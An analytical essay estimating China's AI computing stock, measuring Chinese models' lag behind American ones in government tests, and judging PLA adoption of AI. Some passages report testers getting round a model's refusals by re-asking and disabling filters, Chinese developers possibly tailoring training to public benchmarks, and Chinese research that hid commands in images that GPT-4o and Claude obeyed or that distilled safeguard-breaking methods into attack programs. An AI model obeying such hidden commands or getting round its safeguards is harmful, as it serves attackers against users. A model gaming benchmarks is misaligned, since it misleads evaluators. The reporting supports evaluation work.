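A count of chips can give a very different impression from a count of computing power. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*, citing the Financial Times, reports that Huawei will make about 1.6 million chips in 2026. David Feith of the Hudson Institute quotes an estimate by the Institute for Progress, another Washington think tank, that works out at 155,000 to 400,000 H100e. If both figures are right, the average Huawei chip is worth at most a quarter of an H100. Most of the chips would have to be much weaker than the 910C for that to be true, so the sources are probably counting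 different things or one of them is wrong.

### Reading a data centre from above

AI chips give off so much heat that most large data centres have cooling equipment on the roof or beside the building, where satellites can photograph it. Epoch AI's *Methodology* sets out how to get from the equipment to the chips:

computing power in megawatts = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

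number of chips = computing power ÷ (power per chip × overhead for servers and other equipment)

Cottier and Bye applied the method to a Huawei campus at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest AI sites in China. They found four finished buildings with dense cooling, enough for 286 megawatts of computing equipment. Vapour above a cooling tower and the blur of moving fans suggested that the site was running, although one building showed no sign of activity. They could not see the chips, so they assumed that each building held the chips Huawei was selling about four months before the building opened. They estimated 105,000 of the 910C and 8,000 of the older 910B, or about 81,000 H100e in the three working buildings, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000.

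The top of that range is almost four times the bottom, even for a large site with good photographs. Epoch AI expects 80% of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Its cooling model's estimate for a Google site in Omaha almost exactly matched the capacity stated in a permit. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, analysts first mistook one kind of cooling equipment for another and estimated the capacity at 1.5 gigawatts, which was impossible for a building of that size. Permits make such mistakes easier to catch in the United States, but analysts probably have fewer such documents for Inner Mongolia.

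Computing per megawatt also differs between China and the United States. If Horinger's four buildings use about equal power, the site gets roughly 380 H100e from each megawatt. According to Epoch AI, Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre by computing, has 1.1 million H100e on 946 megawatts, or nearly 1,200 per megawatt. An analyst who measured Horinger's power correctly but assumed it held American chips would overestimate its computing about threefold.

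### How much of the world's computing can be found

Epoch AI estimates that its public database covered 46% of the world's AI computing on 3 December 2026, with a 90% range of 30 to 79%. The share was about 15% when the database opened in November 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. Most of the sites in the database are in the United States. American analysts using open sources can therefore probably locate much less than 46% of China's computing, while Chinese analysts can probably locate more than 46% of America's.

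Large data centres are much easier to find than small ones. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, put the dividing line at about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100e, below which a data centre begins to look like any other commercial building. They rely on one test of an image classifier, which recognised every site in its sample above 10 megawatts and missed all four below it. This is thin evidence for a precise threshold, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. However, Koopmanschap and Barten think that a determined government might be able to hide even a site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e.

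Missing a site of 10,000 H100e would make almost no difference to an estimate of China's total, which runs to millions, but it would matter a great deal to someone trying to find out whether a particular secret project exists. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) consider tracking chips from the factory more reliable than searching for hidden buildings, because so few companies make the chips.

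### Adding up China's computing

Chinese companies get computing power from legally imported, smuggled and domestic chips, and from chips they rent in other countries. In April 2026, ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimated each source separately.

Legal imports are the easiest to count, because Nvidia and AMD are public companies that report their sales. ChinaTalk estimated them at about 460,000 H100e. That estimate excludes the more than one million gaming and workstation cards that, according to Tom's Hardware, Chinese companies bought from Nvidia in 2026.

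Smuggled chips are much harder to count. In 2025 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers had brought 140,000 chips into China in 2024, with a 90% range of 20,000 to 800,000. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates the total through 2025 in two ways. The first starts from chips that prosecutors or journalists say went missing on their way to legitimate buyers, and gives 530,000 H100e. The second multiplies the number of black-market dealers in China by how much each sells, and gives 700,000. The combined estimate is 660,000, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

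The documented smuggling cases add up to only about 280,000 H100e, and two of them account for nearly 90% of that. One involves Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore that imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips. Nvidia could find only about 86,000 of them at Megaspeed's sites. To estimate the total, Epoch AI had to guess what share of smuggling is discovered. It chose about 25%, with a range of 10 to 80%, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud.

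ChinaTalk's own smuggling estimate, 452,000 H100e, is fairly close to Epoch AI's, but the agreement is weak confirmation because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS estimate and Epoch AI borrowed from the CNAS method. Customs records are a better check because they are a different kind of source. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. This gap supports the view that smuggling is large, though it covers only one route.

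For domestic chips, ChinaTalk added up shipments from Huawei and nine smaller companies and got 904,000 H100e. For rented chips, it estimated about one million, most of them in Southeast Asia, after allowing for unreported sites. The cloud companies refused to say how much of their computing serves Chinese customers. Another analysis, *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, could only narrow the amount to between 670,000 and 9 million H100e.

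The table uses ChinaTalk's figures for everything except smuggling, for which it uses Epoch AI's more detailed work. All figures are in thousands of H100e and describe roughly the start of 2026.

| Channel | Central estimate | Range | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460 | 395–570 | ChinaTalk |
| Smuggled chips | 660 | 290–1,600 | Epoch AI |
| Domestic chips | 904 | 560–1,100 | ChinaTalk |
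| Rented abroad | 1,026 | 600–1,800 | ChinaTalk |
| Sum | 3,050 | 1,845–5,070 | |

Adding up the low ends and the high ends, as the last row does, gives too wide a range unless all four estimates are wrong in the same direction. If the errors are independent, some will cancel out. A rough rule is to take each channel's distance from its central estimate to the end of its range, square these distances, add them and take the square root:

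below: √(65² + 370² + 344² + 426²) ≈ 664

above: √(110² + 940² + 196² + 774²) ≈ 1,238

That gives a total of about 3.1 million H100e, with a range of 2.4 to 4.3 million. The right range is probably somewhat wider, because the estimates share some errors. For instance, a wrong guess about how many advanced chips reached Asian middlemen would affect both the smuggled and the rented figures. ChinaTalk's published range of 1.8 to 4.8 million is almost exactly what you get by adding up all its low estimates and all its high ones, so it is probably wider than the 90% range it is supposed to be.

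A colleague at ChinaTalk also estimated the total from the demand side, based on how much computing China's AI companies would need for their work, and got 2.8 million. The two did not compare notes until they had finished. Their agreement is encouraging, but some of it may be luck, because the colleague admits that the demand-side figure involved even more guesswork.

China's total has grown since then. The Institute for Progress put it at 4.6 million H100e in the autumn of 2026, including about one million rented, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, a Russian account of the study. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimated in November that China rents about 1.2 million H100e, about a fifth of its supply, which implies a total of around 6 million. Rentals may soon become easier for Washington to count. A US rule issued on 16 November requires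 overseas data centres to get a licence if they give Chinese companies more than about 760 H100s' worth of computing, and the applications should show who is renting what.

The Chinese government publishes its own total, which was 2,592 exaflops of AI computing at the end of September 2026, according to 24 Chasa's *Китай ще увеличи изчислителните си мощности за ИИ до 10 000 екзафлопса* (2026), a Bulgarian report of an official presentation. An exaflop is 10¹⁸ operations a second, but the report doesn't give the precision of the operations. The total is 1.3 million H100e if they are the 8-bit operations that define an H100e, or 2.6 million if they are 16-bit operations, which an H100 does half as fast. Even the higher figure is well below the 3.6 million that the Institute for Progress's numbers imply for chips inside China. The official count may leave out smuggled chips, or the outside estimates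 may be too high.

### Electricity and prices as checks

Electricity supply limits how many chips a country can run, but in China that limit is high. Yew and Wen (2026), in *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage*, describe the country's huge expansion of power generation as its advantage over the United States. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, tracked more than 1,000 Chinese data centres with a combined capacity of over 24 gigawatts, after finding that published estimates differed by a factor of 15. At Horinger's 380 H100e per megawatt, 24 gigawatts could support about 9 million H100e, but the true limit is lower because many of those data centres do ordinary computing. This check can rule out an estimate of 20 million H100e, but it can't establish whether 4.6 million or 6 million is closer to the truth.

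Prices may be more informative. Tom's Hardware reported that a rack of Nvidia's B300 chips sold for $2.8 million in China in 2026, compared with about $600,000 elsewhere. Buyers would be unlikely to pay almost five times the normal price if China had a large hidden supply of advanced chips.

### From chips to capability

As with the CIA's rouble estimates, the weakest step is the conversion, in this case from computing power to AI capability. The non-profit 80,000 Hours, which publishes research and interviews on AI, reports that the United States has about 16 times as much computing power as China, and that researchers would therefore expect Chinese models to be about 13 months behind. The measured lag is about six and a half months.

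If the chip count were wrong and China really had twice as much computing as analysts think, the error would explain only about half of the difference between the expected lag and the measured one. The estimated sixteenfold American lead is four doublings, so if each doubling is worth the same amount of time, each accounts for 3.25 of the expected 13 months. With twice as much Chinese computing, the American lead would be eightfold and the expected lag a little under 10 months.

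The 16-fold figure is open to question. ServerNews reports it as a ratio of computing for training, while ChinaTalk found in April that China had access to more than an eighth of the world's AI computing. That would mean the rest of the world had less than seven times as much as China. By the same rule, a sevenfold lead implies a lag of about nine months.

Efficiency probably explains much of the remaining difference. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* describes how a company with few chips can get more out of them by inventing better methods, copying the leading companies' methods, or using the leaders' models to train its own. The last includes distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. The Institute for Progress estimated that distillation closes about half the gap, as if Chinese companies had four times as many chips.

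According to *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026), researchers developed about half of the technical innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with computing power equivalent to less than 8 H100 chips. Research on this scale is not visible from a satellite. Testing such ideas at full scale takes far more computing, so large improvements in efficiency may still leave some physical trace.

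The total also combines chips used to train models with chips used to run them for customers. Chinese officials expect running models to take up 85% of the country's AI computing by 2030. Nvidia's H20, designed for the Chinese market, counts as only about 0.15 H100e, yet ChinaTalk considers it arguably better than an H100 at serving users. Domestic chips, by contrast, make up a large part of the total, but RAND's *Full Stack* (2025) found that developers had trained fewer than ten models on Huawei hardware by mid-2025. ChinaTalk reports an analysis by Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, that found signs of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in six leading Chinese models. Chinese companies can get those chips only by renting or smuggling them. When ChinaTalk counted only computing suitable for training the most advanced models, the rented share rose from a fifth to a third.

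Some hardware also sits idle. Epoch AI finds that large AI data centres typically average 60 to 80% of their power capacity. Everlyn and colleagues call it lazy to assume, as reports often do, that Chinese data centres are largely empty. But RAND found that Chinese industrial policy sends some chips to companies that use them inefficiently.

These uncertainties can outweigh the uncertainty about the number of chips. For example, if 80% of the Institute for Progress's total of 4.6 million H100e is in use and half of that is training models, China has about 1.8 million H100e used for training. If 60% is in use and 15% of that is training models, it has about 0.4 million. The same stock of chips is therefore consistent with training efforts that differ by a factor of more than four, before accounting for efficiency.

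## Testing the AI models an adversary releases

Analysts who count an adversary's chips must still guess how well it has used them. Testing a released model removes much of that guesswork, because testers can give it the same tasks as its rivals. They usually report the result as a lag in months. CAISI, the US testing institute, has explained how it estimates that lag, first for DeepSeek V4 Pro in May 2026 and then for GLM-5.2, a model from the Beijing company Z.ai, in July.

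### From a model to a number of months

The tester should choose the tests before seeing any results, because otherwise it could keep only those that gave the answer it wanted. CAISI committed to its list in advance and tested V4 on nine tests in five fields: hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics.

Next, the tester runs the model on machines it controls. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI downloaded the model and ran it on cloud servers instead of using Z.ai's own service, where the company could in principle have altered the model or recorded the questions. The tester also has to choose which version of the model to run. CAISI chose a compressed version that stores numbers in 8 bits instead of 16, because Z.ai seems to give its own users that version.

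The tester then checks its set-up by reproducing some of the developer's published scores. CAISI matched Z.ai's figures on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and on the AIME 2026 mathematics competition.

The scores also need a common scale, since 70% on a hard test can be more impressive than 95% on an easy one. CAISI uses an approach based on item response theory, which psychologists developed to estimate the ability of students and the difficulty of exam questions together. CAISI treats AI models as the students and tasks as the questions:

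success probability = σ(capability − difficulty)

Here σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), a function that turns any number into a probability. A model whose capability equals a task's difficulty solves it half the time. A computer then finds the capabilities and difficulties that best fit all the models' results on all the tasks. CAISI gives each field equal weight.

Under this formula, a model's odds of solving a task are e^(capability − difficulty). Dividing one model's odds by another's on the same task cancels the difficulty and leaves e^(difference in capability). The method therefore assumes that the ratio of two models' odds is the same on every task.

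CAISI scaled its scores so that every 200 points triples a model's odds of solving a given task. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 scored 800, a gap of 460 points, so GPT-5.5's odds were 3^(460/200), or about 12.5, times V4's. (CAISI's July report describes the scale as tenfold for every 400 points, which would make the ratio about 14.) At 12.5 times the odds, GPT-5.5 should solve a task 93% of the time if V4 solves it half the time, and 58% of the time if V4 solves it 10% of the time.

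Individual tests show smaller gaps. In one hacking test, GPT-5.5 solved 71% of the tasks and V4 solved 32%, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving a task were only about five times V4's. This is partly because tests mix easy and hard tasks. Suppose V4 solves 90% of the easy half of a test and 2% of the hard half, for an average of 46%. If GPT-5.5 had 12.5 times V4's odds on every task, it would solve 99% of the easy half and 20% of the hard half, for an average of 60%. GPT-5.5's odds calculated from these averages would be less than twice V4's.

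CAISI estimated the lag in months by looking for an American model about as capable as V4. It found GPT-5, which was released about eight months earlier. It also drew a trend line through each country's successive best models, and the Chinese line ran roughly eight months behind the American one.

Random error in the scores makes little difference to this result. If the American frontier gained 460 points in those eight months, or almost 60 a month, V4's margin of error of 28 points equals about half a month of progress. The date of the comparison matters more, because the lag grows by a month for every month without a better Chinese model and drops when one arrives. A country that is six months behind on release day and releases a new best model every three months is nine months behind just before the next release.

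### The developer's tests and everyone else's

DeepSeek's own figures put V4 only two months behind, about level with GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Opus 4.6. CAISI's results suggest what accounts for the other six months of the estimated lag. A held-out test uses questions the developer has not seen.

| Test | Access | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | Public | 96% | 91% | 87% | 90% |
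| FrontierScience | Public | 79% | 72% | 74% | 74% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | Public | 81% | 79% | 73% | 74% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | Public | 100% | 92% | 90% | 97% |
| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | Public | 96% | 95% | 93% | 96% |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | Public | 99% | 94% | 92% | 96% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | Public | 71% | 46% | 32% | 32% |
| PortBench (software) | Held-out | 78% | 60% | 41% | 44% |
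| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning) | Semi-private | 79% | 63% | No result | 46% |

V4 scored within five points of Opus 4.6 on each of the first six tests and beat it on four, but it was 14 to 17 points behind on the last three. The two software tests make the best comparison because they cover the same field, and V4 trailed by 5 points on the public test and 16 on the held-out one.

One explanation is that DeepSeek trained V4, deliberately or not, on material close to the public tests. But GPT-5.4 mini, a small American model, has almost the same pattern of scores. It trailed Opus 4.6 by 6 points on the public software test and by 19 on the held-out one. Either OpenAI did the same thing, or weaker models in general do relatively well on the public tests, perhaps because those tests are easier. Secrecy can't explain the whole gap anyway, since the hacking test is public. (CAISI also estimated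 V4's score on that test from a subset of the tasks.)

The mix of tests also affects the overall result. ARC-AGI-2 was the only abstract reasoning test used on V4, so one set of puzzles determined its result in a field that counted for a fifth of the total.

Other researchers have found the same difference between public and private tests. Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment* reports that Håvard Tveit Ihle of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment found Chinese models to be four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten months behind on private ones. He thinks Chinese companies tailor their training to the public tests, possibly without meaning to.

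CAISI also checked Z.ai's claim that GLM-5.2 ranked between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 at coding. On PortBench, GLM-5.2 scored 42%, against 61% for Opus 4.8, and was significantly worse than even Opus 4.6. Overall, it matched GPT-5.2, which was six months older. That gap is shorter than V4's eight months, but the two figures are not strictly comparable because CAISI had left ARC-AGI-2 out of its tests by then.

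### The lag in hacking

GLM-5.2 was closer to the frontier in hacking. On the separate scale that CAISI fits for hacking, it matched Opus 4.6, which was released four months earlier.

UK AISI measured the same thing in two ways. In one, it gave models five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, each testing a particular skill such as finding a flaw in a website. The easiest tasks suited a technically minded novice, and the hardest needed more than ten years' experience. AISI also found on these tasks that GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Opus 4.6 at every level of difficulty. V4 matched Opus 4.5, a model five months older.

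The institute also put the models into simulated company networks, where they had to plan and carry out a whole attack. One simulation, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, finishing level with a model almost seven months older. V4 did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not at the frontier even when released.

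These results gave the estimated gap of four to seven months. AISI puts less weight on the simulated networks because it has fewer of them and can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks a hacking skill or because it loses track of a long task. Chinese and other open-weight models released between January and September 2025 had trailed by six to ten months, so the gap had narrowed.

### The Kimi K3 episode

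Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. It became the first Chinese model to lead Code Arena: Frontend, which ranks models by how often people prefer their web-page code. The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code* gives its score as 1,679, against 1,631 for Anthropic's Fable 5. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* cited this result, along with K3's place above Opus 4.8 in a broader text ranking, as evidence that America's lead was gone.

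The result was real but narrow. If the ranking uses the usual scale, on which a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds, K3's 48-point lead means people would prefer its work about 57% of the time. K3 did far worse at hard mathematics. It solved about 39% of the problems in the hardest part of FrontierMath, a set of expert-level problems, while some American models solved close to 90%.

CAISI and UK AISI published their joint test of K3's hacking a week after its release. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws in part of the Chrome browser into working attacks, K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. But according to CAISI, K3 reached the most serious outcome, in which the attacker can run any code on the target, on none of the 41 flaws, while the best models reached it on 20 on average. The sample is small, but zero successes in 41 would be unlikely if K3's true success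 rate were above about 7%.

On The Last Ones, K3 reached step 17 on average and the best American models reached step 28.5. The two most reliable American models completed the attack in six and seven of their ten attempts. K3 completed it once in ten attempts, which is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%.

The institutes could run only some of their tests because of how Moonshot was hosting K3. K3's overall hacking score therefore came from ExploitBench alone and had a wider margin of error than any other model's. The result is good evidence that K3 was behind at building attacks, but it can't reliably show how far behind K3 was at hacking in general.

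Chinese models evidently don't always do worse when the questions are secret. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) ranked K3 second, behind Fable 5, on a test of office work such as preparing spreadsheets and presentations, and the firm keeps all the test's questions secret. K3 took nearly an hour per task and cost more to run than Opus 4.8.

In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger thezvi rejected the Axios headline and estimated that K3 was at least four months behind, with a best guess of six. K3's preliminary score on Epoch AI's general index was exactly on the existing trend for Chinese models, so an analyst following that trend should have expected a model about this good. The score was better evidence about the lag than first place in one ranking, because the index combines many tests.

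### GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro

A developer's own figures are sometimes accurate. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August 2026. On its page for the model, *GLM-5.3*, it attributes all the gains over GLM-5.2 to further training of the same base model and reports that scores on tests of building cyberattacks more than doubled. Japan's AI safety institute tested the model and also found that this ability had more than doubled, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

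*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that CAISI's assessment, published on 17 September, found GLM-5.3 to be the best open-weight model at hacking. CAISI put its lag behind leading American models at around four months, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. Epoch AI estimates a longer lag in Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, which compares GLM-5.3 with the best closed models on Epoch AI's own hacking index.

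Results from other tests of GLM-5.3 vary just as much. Anthropic ran ExploitBench on GLM-5.3 and on its own Mythos Preview, which it had announced in April but restricted because of the model's hacking ability. GLM-5.3 built a complete attack in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, according to Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*. A difference that small could easily be chance, so on this test China had caught up with an April model by August. But the security firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed only 3 of 13 longer attack scenarios, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed 9 of 10 in a similar but not identical test.

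In software engineering, GLM-5.3 ranked second to Fable 5 on an outside test called FrontierSWE, KrASIA reports.

Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October. Franzen (2026) reports in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* that it overtook GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis's general index. OpenAI was still building GPT-6 in mid-July, so Moonshot reached Astra's level on that index at most about three months after OpenAI did. This result is harder to dismiss than K3's success in July, because Artificial Analysis (2026) gave held-out tests more weight in September "to prevent gaming". Neither CAISI nor UK AISI appears to have published a test of K3.1 Pro, so its hacking ability is still largely unknown.

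The American frontier has also moved. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Fable 5.2 scored 174 on Epoch AI's general index in November, five points above GPT-6 Astra. Epoch AI's most recent published estimate of the lag in general ability is still the earlier figure of about seven months. Epoch AI has also changed its scoring so that it can give the probability that one model is more capable than another. For example, it gives Astra a 72% chance of being more capable than Anthropic's Opus 5.5. The same method could give the probability that China's best model has passed a particular American one, which would often be more useful than a lag in months.

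The main measurements in months are:

| Chinese model | Measured by | Tests | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (April 2026) | CAISI | Tests DeepSeek reported | 2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI | Nine tests in five fields | 8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | UK AISI | Short hacking tasks | 5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | UK AISI | Simulated networks | More than 7 |
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | CAISI | Nine tests in four fields | 6 |
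| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | Hacking | 4 |
| GLM-5.2 | UK AISI | Short hacking tasks | 4 |
| GLM-5.2 | UK AISI | Simulated networks | Almost 7 |
| GLM-5.3 (August 2026) | CAISI, reported by The Straits Times | Hacking | About 4 |
| GLM-5.3 | Barry for Epoch AI | Hacking | 6–7 |

### Can outsiders trust CAISI's figures?

CAISI is part of the US Commerce Department, and outsiders can't check its PortBench scores without seeing the secret questions. When CAISI published its first evaluation of DeepSeek's models in September 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said it was clear that "American AI dominates". The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggested that CAISI probably had a political agenda. It also noted that CAISI's results for V4 showed a widening gap, while Artificial Analysis's index showed a fairly steady one.

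An unpublished test by a government with a stake in the result deserves less weight than one that anyone can repeat. But seven of the nine tests used on V4 are public, and Ihle's private tests gave a similar lag. CAISI has also published results favorable to Chinese companies, including the four-month lag in hacking, though officials who want tighter controls can also benefit from reporting a short lag. CAISI's numbers are probably sound for the tests it ran, but its choice of tests is more open to dispute.

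### Did the testers get the best out of the Chinese models?

A model's score depends on its instructions, its tools and how long it is allowed to work. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2's mathematics scores were 5 to 10% lower without a prompt that Z.ai had written. A Chinese agency that spent months tuning the model for hacking would probably get better hacking performance from it than either institute did.

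Testing models with too little effort affects the estimated lag less than the scores, because the American models would improve with more effort too. UK AISI repeated its comparison with 20 times as much text allowed per task and a larger set of tasks, and each Chinese model still matched the same American ones. The estimated lag would be too long only if the Chinese models gained more from the extra effort than the American ones.

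Comparing models under equal limits also leaves out differences in price. AISI estimated that a long run on one of its networks cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4. An attacker needs only one success and can pay for many attempts. If K3's true success rate is one in ten, and each try is independent, ten tries give it a 65% chance of at least one success. On a real network, though, early failures might alert defenders.

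### Is it fair to switch off safeguards only on American models?

CAISI switched off the outside filters that normally block dangerous requests to the American models. The Chinese models had no such filters to remove, because CAISI downloaded and ran them itself, so this difference in treatment shouldn't have biased the comparison in the American models' favour. CAISI left in place the refusals that developers had trained into both sides' models, but these did little to hold the Chinese models back. GLM-5.2 never refused in a check on ten ExploitBench tasks, and AISI got round V4's occasional refusals by asking again.

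Removing the filters is therefore the right way to compare what two countries can build, but not what a criminal can use, because the public versions of the American models still have the filters. For criminal use, the American lead is smaller than the measured lag, and the open-weight model may be more useful for some tasks.

### How much do the models remember?

Irregular also tested whether GLM-5.3 could find flaws in open-source software. In about 80% of the successful runs the firm examined, the model had drawn on code it remembered from training, according to Qazinform's *Chinese AI model raises cybersecurity concerns in new tests*. The model may therefore have recalled some of the flaws rather than discovered them.

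American models memorize public material too, but memorization probably still makes China's lag look shorter than it is. Analysts measure the lag by matching a new Chinese model with an older American one. The newer model's training data usually run to a later date, so they are more likely to include the test questions or discussions of them.

Held-out tests reduce this problem but don't remove it. CAISI ran the Chinese models on its own servers but reached the OpenAI and Anthropic models through online services, so it had to send its secret questions to servers it didn't control. There is no evidence that anyone trained on them. Fresh tasks are a further safeguard. Epoch AI gave GLM-5.3 security fixes for the Firefox browser that had not yet reached users, and the model worked out how to attack six recent versions for about $1,000 each, though it failed to do the same to Chrome. It could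 hardly have memorised the Firefox attacks.

### Can one number describe an uneven model?

CAISI's formula gives each model a single number for capability, as if a model that is better at mathematics were equally better at everything else. Chinese models have not followed that pattern. In CAISI's tests in late 2025, Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking scored 93% on a mathematics test and 40% on a hacking test, while GPT-5 scored 92% and 74%. An average of Kimi's two scores would describe neither ability, and it would change if the tester added another mathematics test or gave hacking more weight.

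The same lag in months can also mean different gaps in capability. American models improved unusually fast at hacking in the spring of 2026, so a four-month lag in August could mean a larger gap than it did a year earlier.

An overall lag is still useful for following a trend, provided the tests stay roughly the same. For a particular decision, the analyst should use the tests closest to the question. UK AISI measured a lag for GLM-5.2 of almost seven months on simulated networks and four months on short tasks. If the question is whether a Chinese model can break into a company's network by itself, the longer lag is more relevant, even though it comes from fewer tests.

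## Judging what the adversary's armed forces have in use

Testing GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 shows what the model can do for anyone who runs it, but not whether the People's Liberation Army (PLA) runs it or for what purpose.

A civilian model usually goes through six steps to become a fielded capability. The armed forces have to buy the model or the equipment to run it, connect it to their own systems, supply it with military data, train people to use it, practise with it in exercises and use it in operations. A project can fail at any step. If it had an 80% chance of getting through each one, it would have only a 26% chance of reaching operations, and still only 33% after the contract was signed.

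| Step | Evidence it leaves | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase | Requests for bids, contract awards | Whether the supplier delivered something that worked |
| Integration | Follow-up contracts, patents, technical papers | Whether it works outside the laboratory |
| Data | Descriptions of datasets, contracts for labelling | What classified data the developers used |
| Training | Courses, purchases of simulators | How skilled the operators are |
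| Exercises | State media footage, accounts from foreign crews nearby | How it would perform against a real enemy |
| Operations | Wreckage, logs of intrusions, encounters | Which model was involved |

A military can also lose a capability it has bought. According to The Cipher Brief, Anthropic was the first company to put frontier models on classified American networks and signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. The two then fell out over autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk. A Chinese analyst who had counted the contract as a lasting American capability would have had to revise the estimate.

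With ordinary weapons, the later steps are easier to observe. Timothy Heath of RAND says in TWZ's *Can U.S. Intel Keep Up With China’s Tsunami Of Weapons Developments?* that American intelligence can learn a good deal about Chinese systems once they are deployed, but much less about those in development. AI software is probably different, because a drone looks the same after its model is replaced. People who meet the other side's forces can help a little. *Peace Disease* (Jones, Heginbotham and Byman, 2026), a study of whether the PLA is ready for battle, drew on sailors, pilots and soldiers from several countries who had encountered Chinese forces. Such witnesses can describe how a crew behaves, but would rarely know what software it was using. Most public evidence about military AI therefore comes from the early steps.

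### What the PLA asks companies to build

In *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) examined more than 9,000 requests for bids that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. They used keywords and a language model to pick AI-related requests out of a larger collection, then read many of them themselves.

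Their broad definition of "AI-related" included data collection, data labelling and hardware that might support AI, so the 9,000 requests do not represent 9,000 AI systems. Requests about running and securing networks seldom mentioned AI techniques. In some requests about satellites, the word "algorithm" may have meant ordinary orbital calculations.

One request was for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once from over 200 miles away. Others were for software to recognise submarines from sonar data, or for a library of material in at least ten languages for making deepfakes. Most budgets were fairly small, many projects had to be finished within three to six months, and none of the requests was for a major weapons system.

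Probasco and colleagues infer that the PLA is experimenting widely, probably with low expectations for any one project, and is looking for suppliers outside the traditional arms industry. They also believe it is trying to counter American strengths at sea and in space. They think the PLA wants AI to help with decisions partly because it distrusts the judgement of its own officers.

These inferences are reasonable, but they are about what the PLA wants. The study could not establish which requests led to working systems. If anything, a request suggests that the unit did not yet have what it asked for. The study also excludes classified documents, and the PLA presumably buys its most sensitive systems in secret, so the public requests may make its AI effort look cheaper and more experimental than it is.

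Contract awards are better evidence than requests because they show that the PLA found a supplier. For the same two years, CSET collected notices of 2,857 AI-related contracts, awarded to 1,560 organisations. There were fewer than a third as many awards as requests, but one purchase can produce several published requests and the PLA may not announce every award, so the share of requests that succeeded could be higher. Only 338 of the organisations (22%) won more than one contract, which fits the picture of many small trials.

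### What military researchers publish

Research papers give some idea of what happens after a purchase. *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* (Cheung, 2026), written for the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research institute, reviews dozens of Chinese papers from 2024 to 2026 about distillation. Many of those papers' authors worked for the PLA, the defence industry or the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

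The papers describe work at very different stages. Members of one PLA unit built a working prototype of a modest tool, using OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to train smaller models that summarise computer code, and reported almost the same quality as GPT-3.5. Researchers at the Army Engineering University have only proposed distilling methods of breaking AI models' safeguards into small programs that could attack continuously. In a laboratory experiment, researchers at Nanjing University of Science and Technology hid written commands in pictures of tanks and warships, and reported that GPT-4o and two versions of Claude followed them.

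Cheung's summary combines these stages, describing distilled models as "either already being used, or … proposed to be used" in policing, surveillance, and military and cyber operations. An estimate of fielded capability depends on which of the two applies, and most of the military papers describe experiments or proposals. Three of the endnotes also give titles that don't match the findings in the text, so anyone relying on those findings should check the original papers.

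Cheung points out that Chinese journals usually publish work one to two years after researchers do it, and therefore treats the papers as evidence of China's minimum current capabilities. This is fair for what the researchers know how to do, but not for what the armed forces use, because many of these projects may never leave the laboratory.

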